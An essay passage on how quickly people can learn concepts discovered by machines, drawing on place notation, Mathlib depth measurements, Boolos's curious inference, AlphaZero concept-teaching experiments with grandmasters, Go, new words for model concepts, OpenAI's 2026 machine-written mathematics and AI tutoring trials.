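Machine concepts might be far from ours and still be quick to learn, because learners rarely have to repeat the work that produced an idea. Mathematicians studied areas and tangents for some two thousand years before Newton and Leibniz developed calculus in the seventeenth century, but a student today can learn to differentiate simple formulas in a few weeks. People who make the compression reply attribute much of this speed to good definitions and notation, which they expect to make machine discoveries easier to learn too.

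Names and notation shorten what people have to write and keep in mind, but they do not always reduce the number of concepts people have to learn, which is what the prerequisite depth argument is about.

### Names for large numbers

Suppose the only symbol for counting is a stroke that stands for one. Writing 999 then takes 999 strokes. With extra symbols for ten and a hundred, it takes nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones, or 27 symbols. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression Is All You Need*, treat this invention, place notation, as the model for how mathematics compresses. Each further power of ten that gets a name makes the range of numbers ten times larger, but adds only nine symbols to the longest of them. Five extra names are enough to write 999,999 in 54 symbols. (Everyday numerals are shorter still, because a single digit 9 replaces nine copies of a symbol.)

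Each name is defined using an earlier one. Ten is ten ones, a hundred is ten tens and a thousand is ten hundreds. The definition of a million is no longer than the definition of ten, although a million is six levels up and ten is only one.

Each place in a number is worth ten times the place to its right. This one rule covers all six levels, so a child doesn't need a separate lesson for each. Few subjects are this regular. When each level introduces a different idea, a learner has to take the levels one at a time.

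### Compression after learning

In *Mathematical Education* (1990), the mathematician William Thurston describes a similar compression in the mind. Someone may struggle for a long time to work through an idea step by step. Once they see it as a whole, they can recall it quickly and use it as a single step in other thinking, much as a stored concept takes up only one place in working memory. In fifth grade, Thurston realised that the answer to 134 divided by 29 is 134/29, a number he could use without doing the tedious division.

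Thurston describes compression as coming after the struggle to understand, so it makes later steps easier without removing the earlier ones. One of his students tried tutoring a child in subtracting fractions and was surprised by how much a beginner had to learn, because the skill had become trivial to him. Thurston also compares mathematics to scaffolding with many interconnected supports, where each layer can be built only after the previous layers are in place.

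Students can also learn a subject at a younger age for reasons that have little to do with better explanations. In the 1940s, according to Thurston, the standard first mathematics course at American colleges was algebra. By 1990, two-thirds of the students entering Princeton could skip at least one semester of calculus because they had already learned it. Meanwhile, schools had dropped side topics such as solid and spherical geometry. Some of the acceleration therefore came from cutting other topics, which did not shorten the path to calculus.

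Chris Olah and Shan Carter (2017) are more hopeful in *Research Debt*. They compare reaching the frontier of research to climbing a mountain that each generation makes a little taller, but they think much of the climb is unnecessary. Researchers publish ideas before making them easy to understand, so newcomers have to work harder to learn them. Olah and Carter call this accumulated unfinished work research debt. Their remedy is distillation, which means reworking an idea, its notation and its pictures until it is easier to grasp. They warn that this often changes the idea itself and can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery.

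Distillation is worthwhile when it has a large audience. More than 100,000 people read Olah's average blog post, so saving each of them one second saves nearly 30 hours in total. A machine concept might have a much smaller audience. Suppose that distilling one takes 1,000 hours and saves each learner 50 hours. Distilling it saves time overall only if more than 20 people learn the concept before a newer system makes it obsolete. An AI system that did the distilling would lower this threshold, but people would still need time to learn the distilled version.

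### Levels in a library of formal mathematics

Neither Thurston nor Olah and Carter measure how much compression helps. Aksenov and colleagues do measure how it works in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in a programming language called Lean. Lean requires authors to write definitions and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. The version that Aksenov and colleagues analysed, from October 2025, has about 460,000 elements, such as definitions, lemmas and theorems. These refer to one another, and all of them rest in the end on basic elements such as "and", lists and the natural numbers. The researchers gave each element three measurements:

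- Its depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of references leading down to the basic elements, which have a depth of zero.
- Its wrapped length is the number of tokens (names, symbols and other small units of text) in the element as its author wrote it.
- Its unwrapped length is the number of basic elements that remain after someone replaces every name with its definition, then replaces the names in those definitions, and so on until no names are left.

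Suppose a theorem refers three times to a lemma that unwraps into 10 basic elements, and twice to a definition that unwraps into 20. The theorem's unwrapped length is 3 × 10 + 2 × 20, or 70.

Depth in Mathlib goes up to about 300. The median wrapped length stays between roughly 50 and 120 tokens at nearly every depth, with at most a slight upward trend, while the median unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level. The element with the greatest unwrapped length, a result in algebraic geometry, would expand to about 10^104 basic symbols. Some very short elements also have enormous unwrapped lengths. One seven-token statement in topology has an unwrapped length of about 10^48 because it refers to something already deep.

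Unwrapped length can double at each level without doubling what people have to learn, because it counts a definition again every time something refers to it. A target at depth ten unwraps into 512 basic parts in both the ladder from the earlier calculations and the tree, but the learner needs only 19 concepts for the ladder and 1,023 for the tree.

Since unwrapped length can't distinguish a ladder from a tree, we can use the size of the library instead. A full tree with 19 levels would need 524,287 elements, which is more than Mathlib contains, yet Mathlib has about 300 levels. Mathlib must therefore reuse earlier results on a huge scale, as a ladder does. This is good evidence that the time needed to learn mathematics doesn't double with every level. It doesn't show how wide the ladder is, though, and a theorem that draws on hundreds of elements at each level could still take a very long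 time to learn.

### Short steps, many levels

The flat wrapped length supports the compression reply. A definition 250 levels up is about as long as one 20 levels up, so a reader who already knows the names in it has no more text to read. The learner also never has to handle anything like 10^104 symbols. If definitions had grown longer with depth, the effort of learning would have risen much faster than the number of concepts.

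But compression doesn't remove the levels. Someone who reads the seven-token statement without knowing what its names mean can at best use it as a black box. To understand it, they need the concepts those names refer to, and the concepts that those depend on.

Three hundred levels might not take long to learn, because the elements are small. If each element takes 14 minutes, the rough figure used earlier for practising one small school skill, a single chain of 300 would take 70 hours, and a ladder of the same depth, with 599 elements, would take about 140. Students usually need years to reach modern algebraic geometry, so the ladder must be much wider than this, or the elements must take much longer to learn, or both. The three measurements don't include the number of different elements behind each theorem, which would be the closest measure of a missing set.

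Token counts are also a poor estimate of learning time. The epsilon-delta definition of a limit fits on one line, but many students need weeks to become comfortable with it. In Lean, a single command can set off a long automatic argument. Aksenov and colleagues count such a command as one token to keep the automatic steps from distorting their results, but a person who wants to know why the step works may have much more to read.

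Depth in Mathlib partly reflects its contributors' choices, as Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge. The library generally records one proof of a theorem, and another proof might be shallower. It also builds real numbers from sequences of fractions, whereas schoolchildren use a number line for years without hearing of that construction. Depth itself can also be defined differently, as it is in another network study of Mathlib from 2026.

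Authors also tend to split a proof that gets too long into named pieces, which keeps each piece short but adds levels. Deleting a name does the opposite. In place notation without a name for a hundred, a thousand is defined as a hundred tens instead of ten hundreds. Its depth falls from three to two, but its definition is ten times as long, and readers have no less to take in. The flat wrapped length is therefore partly a result of good editing, and it shows that people can keep steps short if they are willing to add levels.

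### Shorter statements and shorter routes

Pythagoras's theorem is a simple case in which better notation and a better route have different effects. Euclid stated in words that the square on the side opposite the right angle equals the squares on the other two sides together. Today we write this as a² + b² = c². The formula is much shorter and easier to use, but it removes no step from Euclid's proof, and a beginner must also learn what the letters and the small 2s mean.

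Euclid's proof of the Pythagorean theorem depends on a sequence of theorems about the areas of parallelograms and triangles between the same parallel lines. Many schools now teach a proof that avoids them. It arranges four copies of a right triangle, with legs a and b and hypotenuse c, in two ways inside a square with sides of length a + b. One arrangement leaves a tilted square of area c² uncovered, and the other leaves two squares of areas a² and b². The triangles cover the same area both times, so a² + b² = c². The learner needs to know how areas add up and a little about angles, but not Euclid's theorems about parallelograms. This is an example of reorganisation, in which a new route to the same result has fewer levels.

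Reorganisation answers the prerequisite depth argument more directly than short names do, because it reduces the number of concepts to learn. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, discuss a related practice that programmers call refactoring. If mathematicians change the foundations of a concept but preserve the properties that later results depend on, they shouldn't have to rebuild those results.

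Teachers use this when they begin a calculus course by listing the properties of real numbers instead of constructing the numbers from fractions. Later theorems that use only those properties still hold, but the student takes it on trust that something with those properties exists. This shortcut is therefore partly a black box, unlike the rearrangement of the triangles, which proves the whole theorem.

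Nobody knows how often a shorter route of this kind is available. Researchers could investigate by comparing versions of Mathlib over many years, since a single version can't show whether the depth of old theorems falls as authors find better proofs. Thurston proposed a different way to avoid long chains, which was for schools to teach more topics that "start closer to the ground", such as probability. This is sensible when a teacher can choose the topics, but it doesn't help someone who has to understand a particular AI system if its concepts come at the end of long chains.

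### A proof that needs the right concept

In 1987, the philosopher George Boolos published a problem whose solution is impossibly long without a certain concept and short with it. Three of its five premises define a function f of two whole numbers that grows extremely fast. When the first number is 1, f doubles the second. When it is 2, f gives powers of two, so f(2, 5) is 32. When it is 3, f gives towers of powers, so f(3, 4) is 65,536. The other two premises are that the number 1 has a property D, and that whenever a number has D, so does the next number. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

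Most people can see that this is true, since counting up from 1 eventually reaches every whole number. The direct proof shows that 1 has D, so 2 has it, so 3 has it, and so on up to f(5, 5). Ketland, a philosopher who has written a computer-checked version of the problem, compares the size involved to a tower of at least 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. First-order logic allows statements about all numbers, but not about all properties of numbers. Boolos showed that a first-order proof cannot be much shorter than the direct one if it cannot introduce new lemmas.

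Boolos's short proof uses second-order logic, which allows both. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and also contains the next number after every number in it. A few lemmas show that f(5, 5) belongs to every inductive set. The numbers with property D form an inductive set, so f(5, 5) has property D. According to *Boolos Curious Inference*, the full derivation takes a page or two, and the computer-checked version has fourteen lemmas. As Ketland explains, Kurt Gödel had noticed in 1936 that a more expressive logic can shorten some proofs enormously.

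In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave the problem to programs that search for proofs. The programs failed without help. After the researchers supplied two definitions, one of an inductive set and one of what it means for f(x, y) to belong to every such set, several programs found the lemmas and the proof by themselves. When the researchers combined both ideas in one definition, a program called E finished in a few milliseconds. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) still describes a person supplying the key definition.

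The example supports the compression reply, because a single idea turns a hopeless task into a short one. It also supports premise 1, since nobody could complete the proof without an intermediate idea of this kind. But the idea only removes calculation. Someone who can count already understands each step of the direct proof, just as a chess player understands each move in a tablebase, but has to learn something new to follow the short proof. Compression can therefore make the missing set slightly larger while making the proof short enough to complete.

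One good concept might likewise be enough to explain a machine's result that now rests on an enormous calculation, provided that such a concept exists and somebody finds it. In the experiments by Benzmüller and colleagues, the only thing people had to do was find the concept.

### What cannot be compressed

Most things have no short description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2^(*n* − 10) programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits. Each program prints only one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits. This limit holds in any notation because it comes from counting programs.

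A concept is useful because it picks out some regularity, and regularities make compression possible. Useful concepts therefore differ from random strings, and the counting argument doesn't show that machine concepts will be hard to compress. It does show that compression is never guaranteed, so defenders of the reply need some reason to expect it in the cases that matter.

Aksenov and colleagues look for such a reason by comparing two simple systems of symbols. If each string has 20 letters, all *a* or *b*, a commuting system has only 21 different strings, because order makes no difference and only the number of *a*s matters, while a non-commuting system, where order counts, has 1,048,576.

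In the commuting system, a few names shorten strings a great deal, because place notation works for each letter separately. In the non-commuting system, a name for a particular sequence helps only with strings that contain it, and there are far too many strings for a modest list of names to cover. Aksenov and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such a list shortens strings only by a constant factor. A list that did much better would have to grow exponentially with the length of the strings.

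The measurements from Mathlib look much more like the commuting system than the non-commuting one, even though the order of steps matters in a proof. Definitions are short at every depth, and their unwrapped lengths grow exponentially. Some systems in which order matters also compress well, because compression depends on how quickly the number of different strings grows with their length. Aksenov and colleagues conclude that the mathematics people value is a thin, unusually compressible part of everything that can be proved.

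The match is suggestive but imperfect. The simplest version of the researchers' model does not reproduce the observed relationship between wrapped and unwrapped length, and they have not identified which elements of Mathlib account for most of the compression.

Mathlib is also a selected sample, because it contains only mathematics that people found, thought worthwhile and wrote down. If a result had no proof of manageable length, nobody could have added it. So the success of compression in human mathematics doesn't show that it will work equally well on what AI systems find. Aksenov and colleagues give an example of theorems that probably resist compression. Each is a statement that no assignment of true and false to a long list of variables satisfies some complicated formula. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 assignments. Computer scientists believe that for typical formulas of this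 kind, every proof is exponentially long, whatever definitions people invent.

Such a theorem amounts to a very large check and, like a chess tablebase, gives people no new concept to learn.

Even when an object has a short description, computing the object from it may take a long time. The computer scientist Charles Bennett called this property logical depth and measured it by the running time of the shortest program that produces the object. Logical depth differs from the depth of a prerequisite graph. The expression f(5, 5) has only a few symbols, but no computer could ever write out the number it stands for. A random string has little logical depth, because its shortest program is about as long as the string and simply prints it.

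Chess poses a mild form of the same difficulty. A beginner can learn the rules in an afternoon, and the best way to play follows from them, but good players spend years learning what follows. A short definition of a machine concept might similarly leave people with most of the learning still to do.

### Whether machines must compress too

Barkeshli and colleagues argue that AI mathematicians will also have to keep to compressible paths. Even if they are a billion times faster than people, they will be no better at handling a proof with 10^104 symbols. In Mathlib, the number of basic symbols doubles with each level. A billion is about 2^30, so a machine that could read a billion times as many basic symbols as a person would gain only 30 levels out of 300.

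Speed also helps little in searching for proofs. If a prover has *b* plausible moves at each step, finding a proof of *D* steps takes time roughly proportional to *b*^*D*. With two plausible moves per step, a billionfold increase in speed lets the prover find proofs only about 30 steps longer in the same time. Good heuristics reduce *b*, but the search time still grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Barkeshli and colleagues see new abstractions as the main way to get further.

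This is a convincing argument that machines doing long stretches of mathematics must name things and reuse them. It also makes it less likely that AI systems will work directly with vast structures that have no internal organisation, which is a frightening possibility. It is a weaker reason to expect that people will be able to follow their reasoning. Barkeshli and colleagues say that different reasoners will find different abstractions useful, and they imagine a superhuman mathematician for whom a two-page account of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem is adequate.

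A machine with a large memory might also use a larger vocabulary. Suppose it has a symbol for every square number. Lagrange proved that every whole number is the sum of at most four squares, so no number needs more than four symbols. For example, 999 is 961 + 36 + 1 + 1. The table compares this system with place notation.

| Extra names | Names needed for numbers up to 999 | Most symbols in one number | Names needed for numbers up to 999,999 | Most symbols in one number |
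|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 999 | 0 | 999,999 |
| Powers of ten | 2 | 27 | 5 | 54 |
| Squares | 30 | 4 | 998 | 4 |

Both systems compress numbers very well, but people would find five new names far easier to remember than 998. Squares at least follow a rule that a person could learn in a minute. If a machine had 998 names for unrelated things, a person would have to learn each name separately to read the machine's four-symbol expressions.

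The machine could also take larger steps. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that the scale at which mathematics becomes interesting may differ by a factor of a million between people and AI systems. They consider that factor small compared with the number of possible proofs, but it could be large for a learner. Suppose a machine defines a concept directly from 1,000 familiar ones, and people can combine only ten at a time. Someone would have to invent 100 intermediate concepts, then ten that combine those, and finally the target, for a total of 111 new concepts and a depth of three. If the machine combines a million familiar concepts, people need 111,111 new concepts and a depth of six.

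At 20 hours per concept, the first case takes 2,220 hours, a little more than a year of full-time study, and the second takes more than two million hours. The depth is nearly the same in both cases, but the second has far too many missing concepts for one person to learn. A regular pattern among the parts would greatly reduce these numbers, just as the phrase "an even number" replaces a formula with ten terms. Without such a pattern, the groups of ten might not make sense as concepts.

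The evidence that paths can be compressed is also narrow. Freedman co-wrote both 2026 papers, and one of them, the essay by Barkeshli and colleagues, relies on the other's Mathlib measurements. Mathematics is unusual in that people build its concepts by explicit definition. An image classifier forms its categories by adjusting millions of numbers, without anyone writing down a chain of definitions.

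Developers could try to steer AI systems towards ideas that people can learn. Aksenov and colleagues propose scoring each result by the ratio of its unwrapped length to its wrapped length, so that an AI system exploring mathematics can look for regions where definitions shorten results the most. They warn that this might favour abstraction for its own sake. The score also depends on whose definitions it uses. A system could score very well with results that were short only in its own vocabulary. To favour results that people can follow, developers would have to measure length in concepts that people already have, and add the effort of learning any new ones.

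## What happens when people are taught what machines have found?

The most direct way to find out how long people take to learn machine concepts is to teach them some. Few researchers have tried this with concepts taken from inside an AI system. The most detailed attempt used chess, where programs have long been stronger than people and a player's moves can show whether a lesson has worked.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

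AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and its search procedure explores possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in the network for concepts that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best grandmasters.

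They treat a concept as a direction in the network. When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, and the layer they rely on most produces 16,384. A direction is a set of weights, one for each of those numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

To find the weights, the researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones its search had explored, and looked for the simplest weights that scored the chosen continuation at least as high at every step. Suppose a layer produced only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) for the chosen continuation and (4, 3, 1) for a worse one. Putting all the weight on the second number gives scores of 5 and 3, so this direction might represent whatever made the chosen continuation better. Real directions had to satisfy many such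 comparisons. The researchers used only positions in which a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because these were more likely to involve advanced concepts.

They then checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They used a version that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

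Schut and colleagues also checked each direction for novelty. They tried to reconstruct it from patterns in human games, and again from the same number of patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates pass both checks. Schut, a former chess champion, also went through the ones that passed by hand, as her co-author Been Kim explains in a talk, *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023).

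The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the acknowledgements in an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but with no explanation in words and no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

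| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12, which seems too small. If 13 whole-number changes follow this pattern and add up to 11, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain may still be more than luck would easily produce, but by a much narrower margin than if the standard error were 0.12.

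A more serious weakness is that the researchers describe no control group for the grandmasters, who may simply have learned to look for stranger moves than usual. For the student network, they compared training on a concept's positions with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the grandmasters, though they think it less likely with players who routinely search for unusual ideas. The scores may also understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose another.

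In a puzzle illustrating one of the concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated it to the same square. In one continuation, that weakness lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better game. Players usually sacrifice a queen only for some immediate gain, such as checkmate. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two out of four afterwards.

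### Why the chess concepts were probably shallow

Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas in chess. The way AlphaZero combined them surprised the grandmaster, but a new combination of familiar ideas can be only one step beyond what a player already knows.

The check with the student network made such concepts more likely to reach the grandmasters, because the student had to learn each concept from examples of that concept alone. If a concept depended on three others that the student also lacked, those examples would probably not have been enough, and the researchers would have discarded it. This was a sensible precaution when teaching busy grandmasters, but it means we can infer little from their success about concepts at the end of long chains of prerequisites.

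The student network, however, had a different starting point from a person. It was an earlier version of AlphaZero and may already have had many features that people lack, so a concept could have been one step away for the network and several for a grandmaster. Schut and colleagues caution in the 2023 version that teaching a network may be inherently different from teaching people. Some deep concepts may therefore have passed the check, and they could be among the five on which the grandmasters didn't improve. Four puzzles before and four after are too few to distinguish a deep concept from an unusually hard set of puzzles. The discarded candidates weren't all deep either, since some represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position.

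The study also does not show how long a step takes to learn, because the players had a fixed amount of time and the researchers measured only how many puzzles they solved. Kim says coaches of players at this level may spend weeks, months or sometimes years teaching them one new thing. If so, a single step at the frontier of chess can take far longer than the 20 hours in the earlier calculations. Kim, who is not a chess expert, says she spent hours, if not days, trying to understand the concept with the queen sacrifice.

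Schut and colleagues also looked for signs of how much more people might learn from AlphaZero. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games, then counted the independent directions each set spanned in the network. In one late layer, AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 directions, about 5 per cent more than the 7,857 for the human ones. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain features missing from human play. But the count would be the same whether those features were unrelated or each built on the one before it.

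### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been learning from machines for longer, though without a planned experiment. In 2016 AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and strong programs later became available to everyone. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared that estimate with the one for the program's own choice.

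By this measure, professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried in the same situation before, and these new moves became better.

Some of the improvement could be memory, since players can learn by heart the openings a program plays most often. The essayist Henrik Karlsson, summarising this research, attributes about 40 per cent of the improvement to moves players could have memorised. The rest came from moves that differed from the program's. This is encouraging, because memorisation alone shouldn't help players once they leave the moves they memorised. But the players were full-time professionals, and the study doesn't record how many hours they spent with the programs. It also compares different years, so other improvements in training could have contributed.

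### New words for machine concepts

Chess and Go players can learn from examples because they have a board to look at. A concept inside a language model may be much harder to point to. In *Position*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will need neologisms, or new words, both for machine concepts they want to learn and for human concepts they want to teach to machines. They say a good word is general enough to reuse but specific enough to convey a precise meaning.

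Hewitt, in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, explains how to teach a model a new word. The researchers collect responses that share some quality, such as being very short. They add an invented word to the model's vocabulary and put it in the prompts that go with those responses. Then they adjust only the numbers that represent the new word until prompts with the word tend to produce responses of that kind. In the 2025 position paper, one such word controls the length of a model's responses and another makes them more varied.

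The researchers can then ask the model what the word means. In an early experiment, they trained a word on terse, single-sentence answers and asked Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google, for synonyms, one of which was "lack". They thought this was a failure until they asked the model for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer". It replied with little more than a list of ingredients and the instruction to repeat. Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same clipped tone. "Lack" also worked to some extent on a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hewitt calls such a word a machine-only synonym.

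The example shows that people can use a word to control a model without understanding the word. Anyone can ask for "a lack answer" and get one, but they can't tell from the word what to expect. Hewitt and his collaborators test a model's explanations by putting them back into a prompt and checking whether they have the same effect as the invented word, and "lack" passes this test. A test of human understanding would measure whether a person who had read the explanation could recognise new cases.

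Longer explanations can be clearer. After training on incorrect answers, the model described the new word's meaning as a complete lack of understanding of the prompt, which a person can follow. But the researchers chose the training responses in these examples, so they already had the concept they were naming. Hewitt also says we don't yet know when models can give such descriptions of what they have learned.

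Even an accurate name doesn't remove the prerequisites. In her talk, Kim discusses the Korean word *jeong*, a feeling somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. A sentence gives the rough idea, but Kim says she would have to tell a foreigner a lot about Korean culture before they truly understood it.

### Mathematics written by an AI system

The hardest test so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took a few hours of computing each. About 42 per cent came with a complete computer-checked proof in Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports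 that the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

Mathematicians had great difficulty reading the proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of them yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. She found the paper too badly written for anyone to read without help from an AI system. It relied on earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and its citations were often irrelevant. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra to state the properties of one component, Astra had to combine claims from all over the paper.

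This difficulty comes partly from poor writing, the research debt that Olah and Carter describe. Moshkovitz says the proof also invents a "completely new bizarre code", with a complicated recursive construction that matches neither of the two codes familiar in her field. A code here is a systematic way of representing information, as in error correction. She suspects that another proof might exist using a more natural code. If she is right, people could one day reach the theorem by a shorter route, and would need to learn the strange code only to understand this particular proof.

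Other results seem to stay closer to known ideas. One 199-page paper, edited for readability by OpenAI's staff, is about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. These zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The paper's stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026). In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called it largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article. A famous theorem doesn't have to depend on deep machine concepts, even when only a machine has proved it.

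There are also early signs of machine results building on one another. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is the question of whether some procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The model's 62-page proof that no such procedure exists depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about them. A mathematician who wants to understand the whole argument therefore has to master three machine-written proofs. Four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function. Premise 2 needs this pattern of dependence, but here it is only two levels high, and a theorem that depends on another theorem doesn't always require a new concept.

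No one seems to have measured how many hours it takes to digest one of these results. The available dates show only how much time has passed:

- **Navier–Stokes.** OpenAI released its proof about these equations of fluid flow on 8 September. Mathematicians were still trying to follow it seven weeks later, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge had shown that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper, so anyone who works through the paper may be studying a different proof from the one the computer checked.
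- **The Hodge conjecture.** The October release included a proof of a special case. More than seven weeks later, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said he did not know whether anybody understood it.
- **Yang–Mills theory.** On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that this theory from particle physics is mathematically sound. Five physicists took 15 days to accept that the Lean version proved the right statement. They said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

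Seven weeks is not long in mathematics, where experts normally need months or years to review a major result, even when a person wrote it and can answer questions. The delays are therefore weak evidence that these proofs contain unusually deep concepts, and better evidence that results now take much longer to learn than to produce. If each of the 372 groups took four weeks of full-time study, a guess that is probably low, a mathematician would need about 30 years to get through a single release.

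Using a result takes much less time. Dongryul Kim said the Hodge proof had already removed some technical difficulties from his work, even though no one had yet checked it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also claims that a result the company published in May has inspired further work in mathematics. These reports suggest that machine results can be useful quickly, at least as black boxes. Someone who relies on the Hodge theorem needs to know what it states, which human mathematicians worked out long ago, but not any concept that appears only in the proof.

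Better writing should help with the rest. OpenAI says it will improve the explanations and citations in future releases and pay for workshops on understanding major results. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asks who should make sense of the papers. A senior colleague of hers found one so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. If AI systems can write clear expositions, mathematicians won't have to do all of this work themselves.

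### Whether AI tutors make each step quicker

AI systems might also lower the step cost by teaching. Researchers have tested this in ordinary education, with promising but mixed results.

In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Over two weeks, each student learned one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group exercises. The typical student gained more than twice as much with the tutor, in a median of 49 minutes compared with an hour in class. The estimated effect was between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations. An effect of one standard deviation would move an average student to about the 84th percentile.

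This is a large improvement, but the students took the tests soon after single lessons, so the results don't show whether the advantage would last through a long sequence of topics. Instructors were also able to design the tutor's lessons and supply worked solutions because they already understood the physics. There may be no one yet who understands a new machine concept well enough to write the lesson or notice the tutor's mistakes.

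Students can also use an AI system to avoid learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam that nobody could use AI for. Another group used a chatbot that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. They scored 127 per cent higher in practice than the students without AI, and about the same on the exam.

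Later trials found smaller benefits than the Harvard study. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues evaluated a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which teachers guided students as they practised English with a chatbot. The programme raised test scores by about 0.31 standard deviations, but the comparison group had no such programme, so some of the gain may come from the extra hours of study. Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi ran a British trial with 165 pupils, in which human tutors supervised an AI system that wrote most of the messages. Pupils taught this way solved 66.2 per cent of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 per cent for those who had human tutors alone. This trial is the most relevant to chains of prerequisites because it tested whether learning one topic helped with another, though the difference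 was modest and the sample was small.

All four trials used material that people had long understood. Teachers knew which ideas had to come first, which mistakes to expect and what a correct answer looked like. The results therefore suggest that AI tutors could help people learn the familiar, early prerequisites of a distant concept more quickly, but they provide little evidence about the later prerequisites that no human has learned.

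If good AI teaching halved the time per concept from 20 hours to 10, someone could learn 8,000 concepts instead of 4,000 in a working life of 80,000 hours. On a ladder, which has two concepts per level, they would climb 4,000 levels instead of 2,000. On a tree, they would complete twelve levels instead of eleven. If the depth of machine concepts doubled with each generation of AI systems, people could keep up for just one more generation. Faster teaching therefore answers the prerequisite depth argument well only if depth grows slowly and prerequisites overlap.

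Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) go further in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, proposing that language models actively teach people how the models work. In conversation, a model would estimate what the user knows and adapt its explanations to that. This could save a learner from repeating familiar material or following a learning sequence that suits someone else. They accept that such conversations would give a less complete account of the model than other methods and are less suitable when the model might be deceptive.

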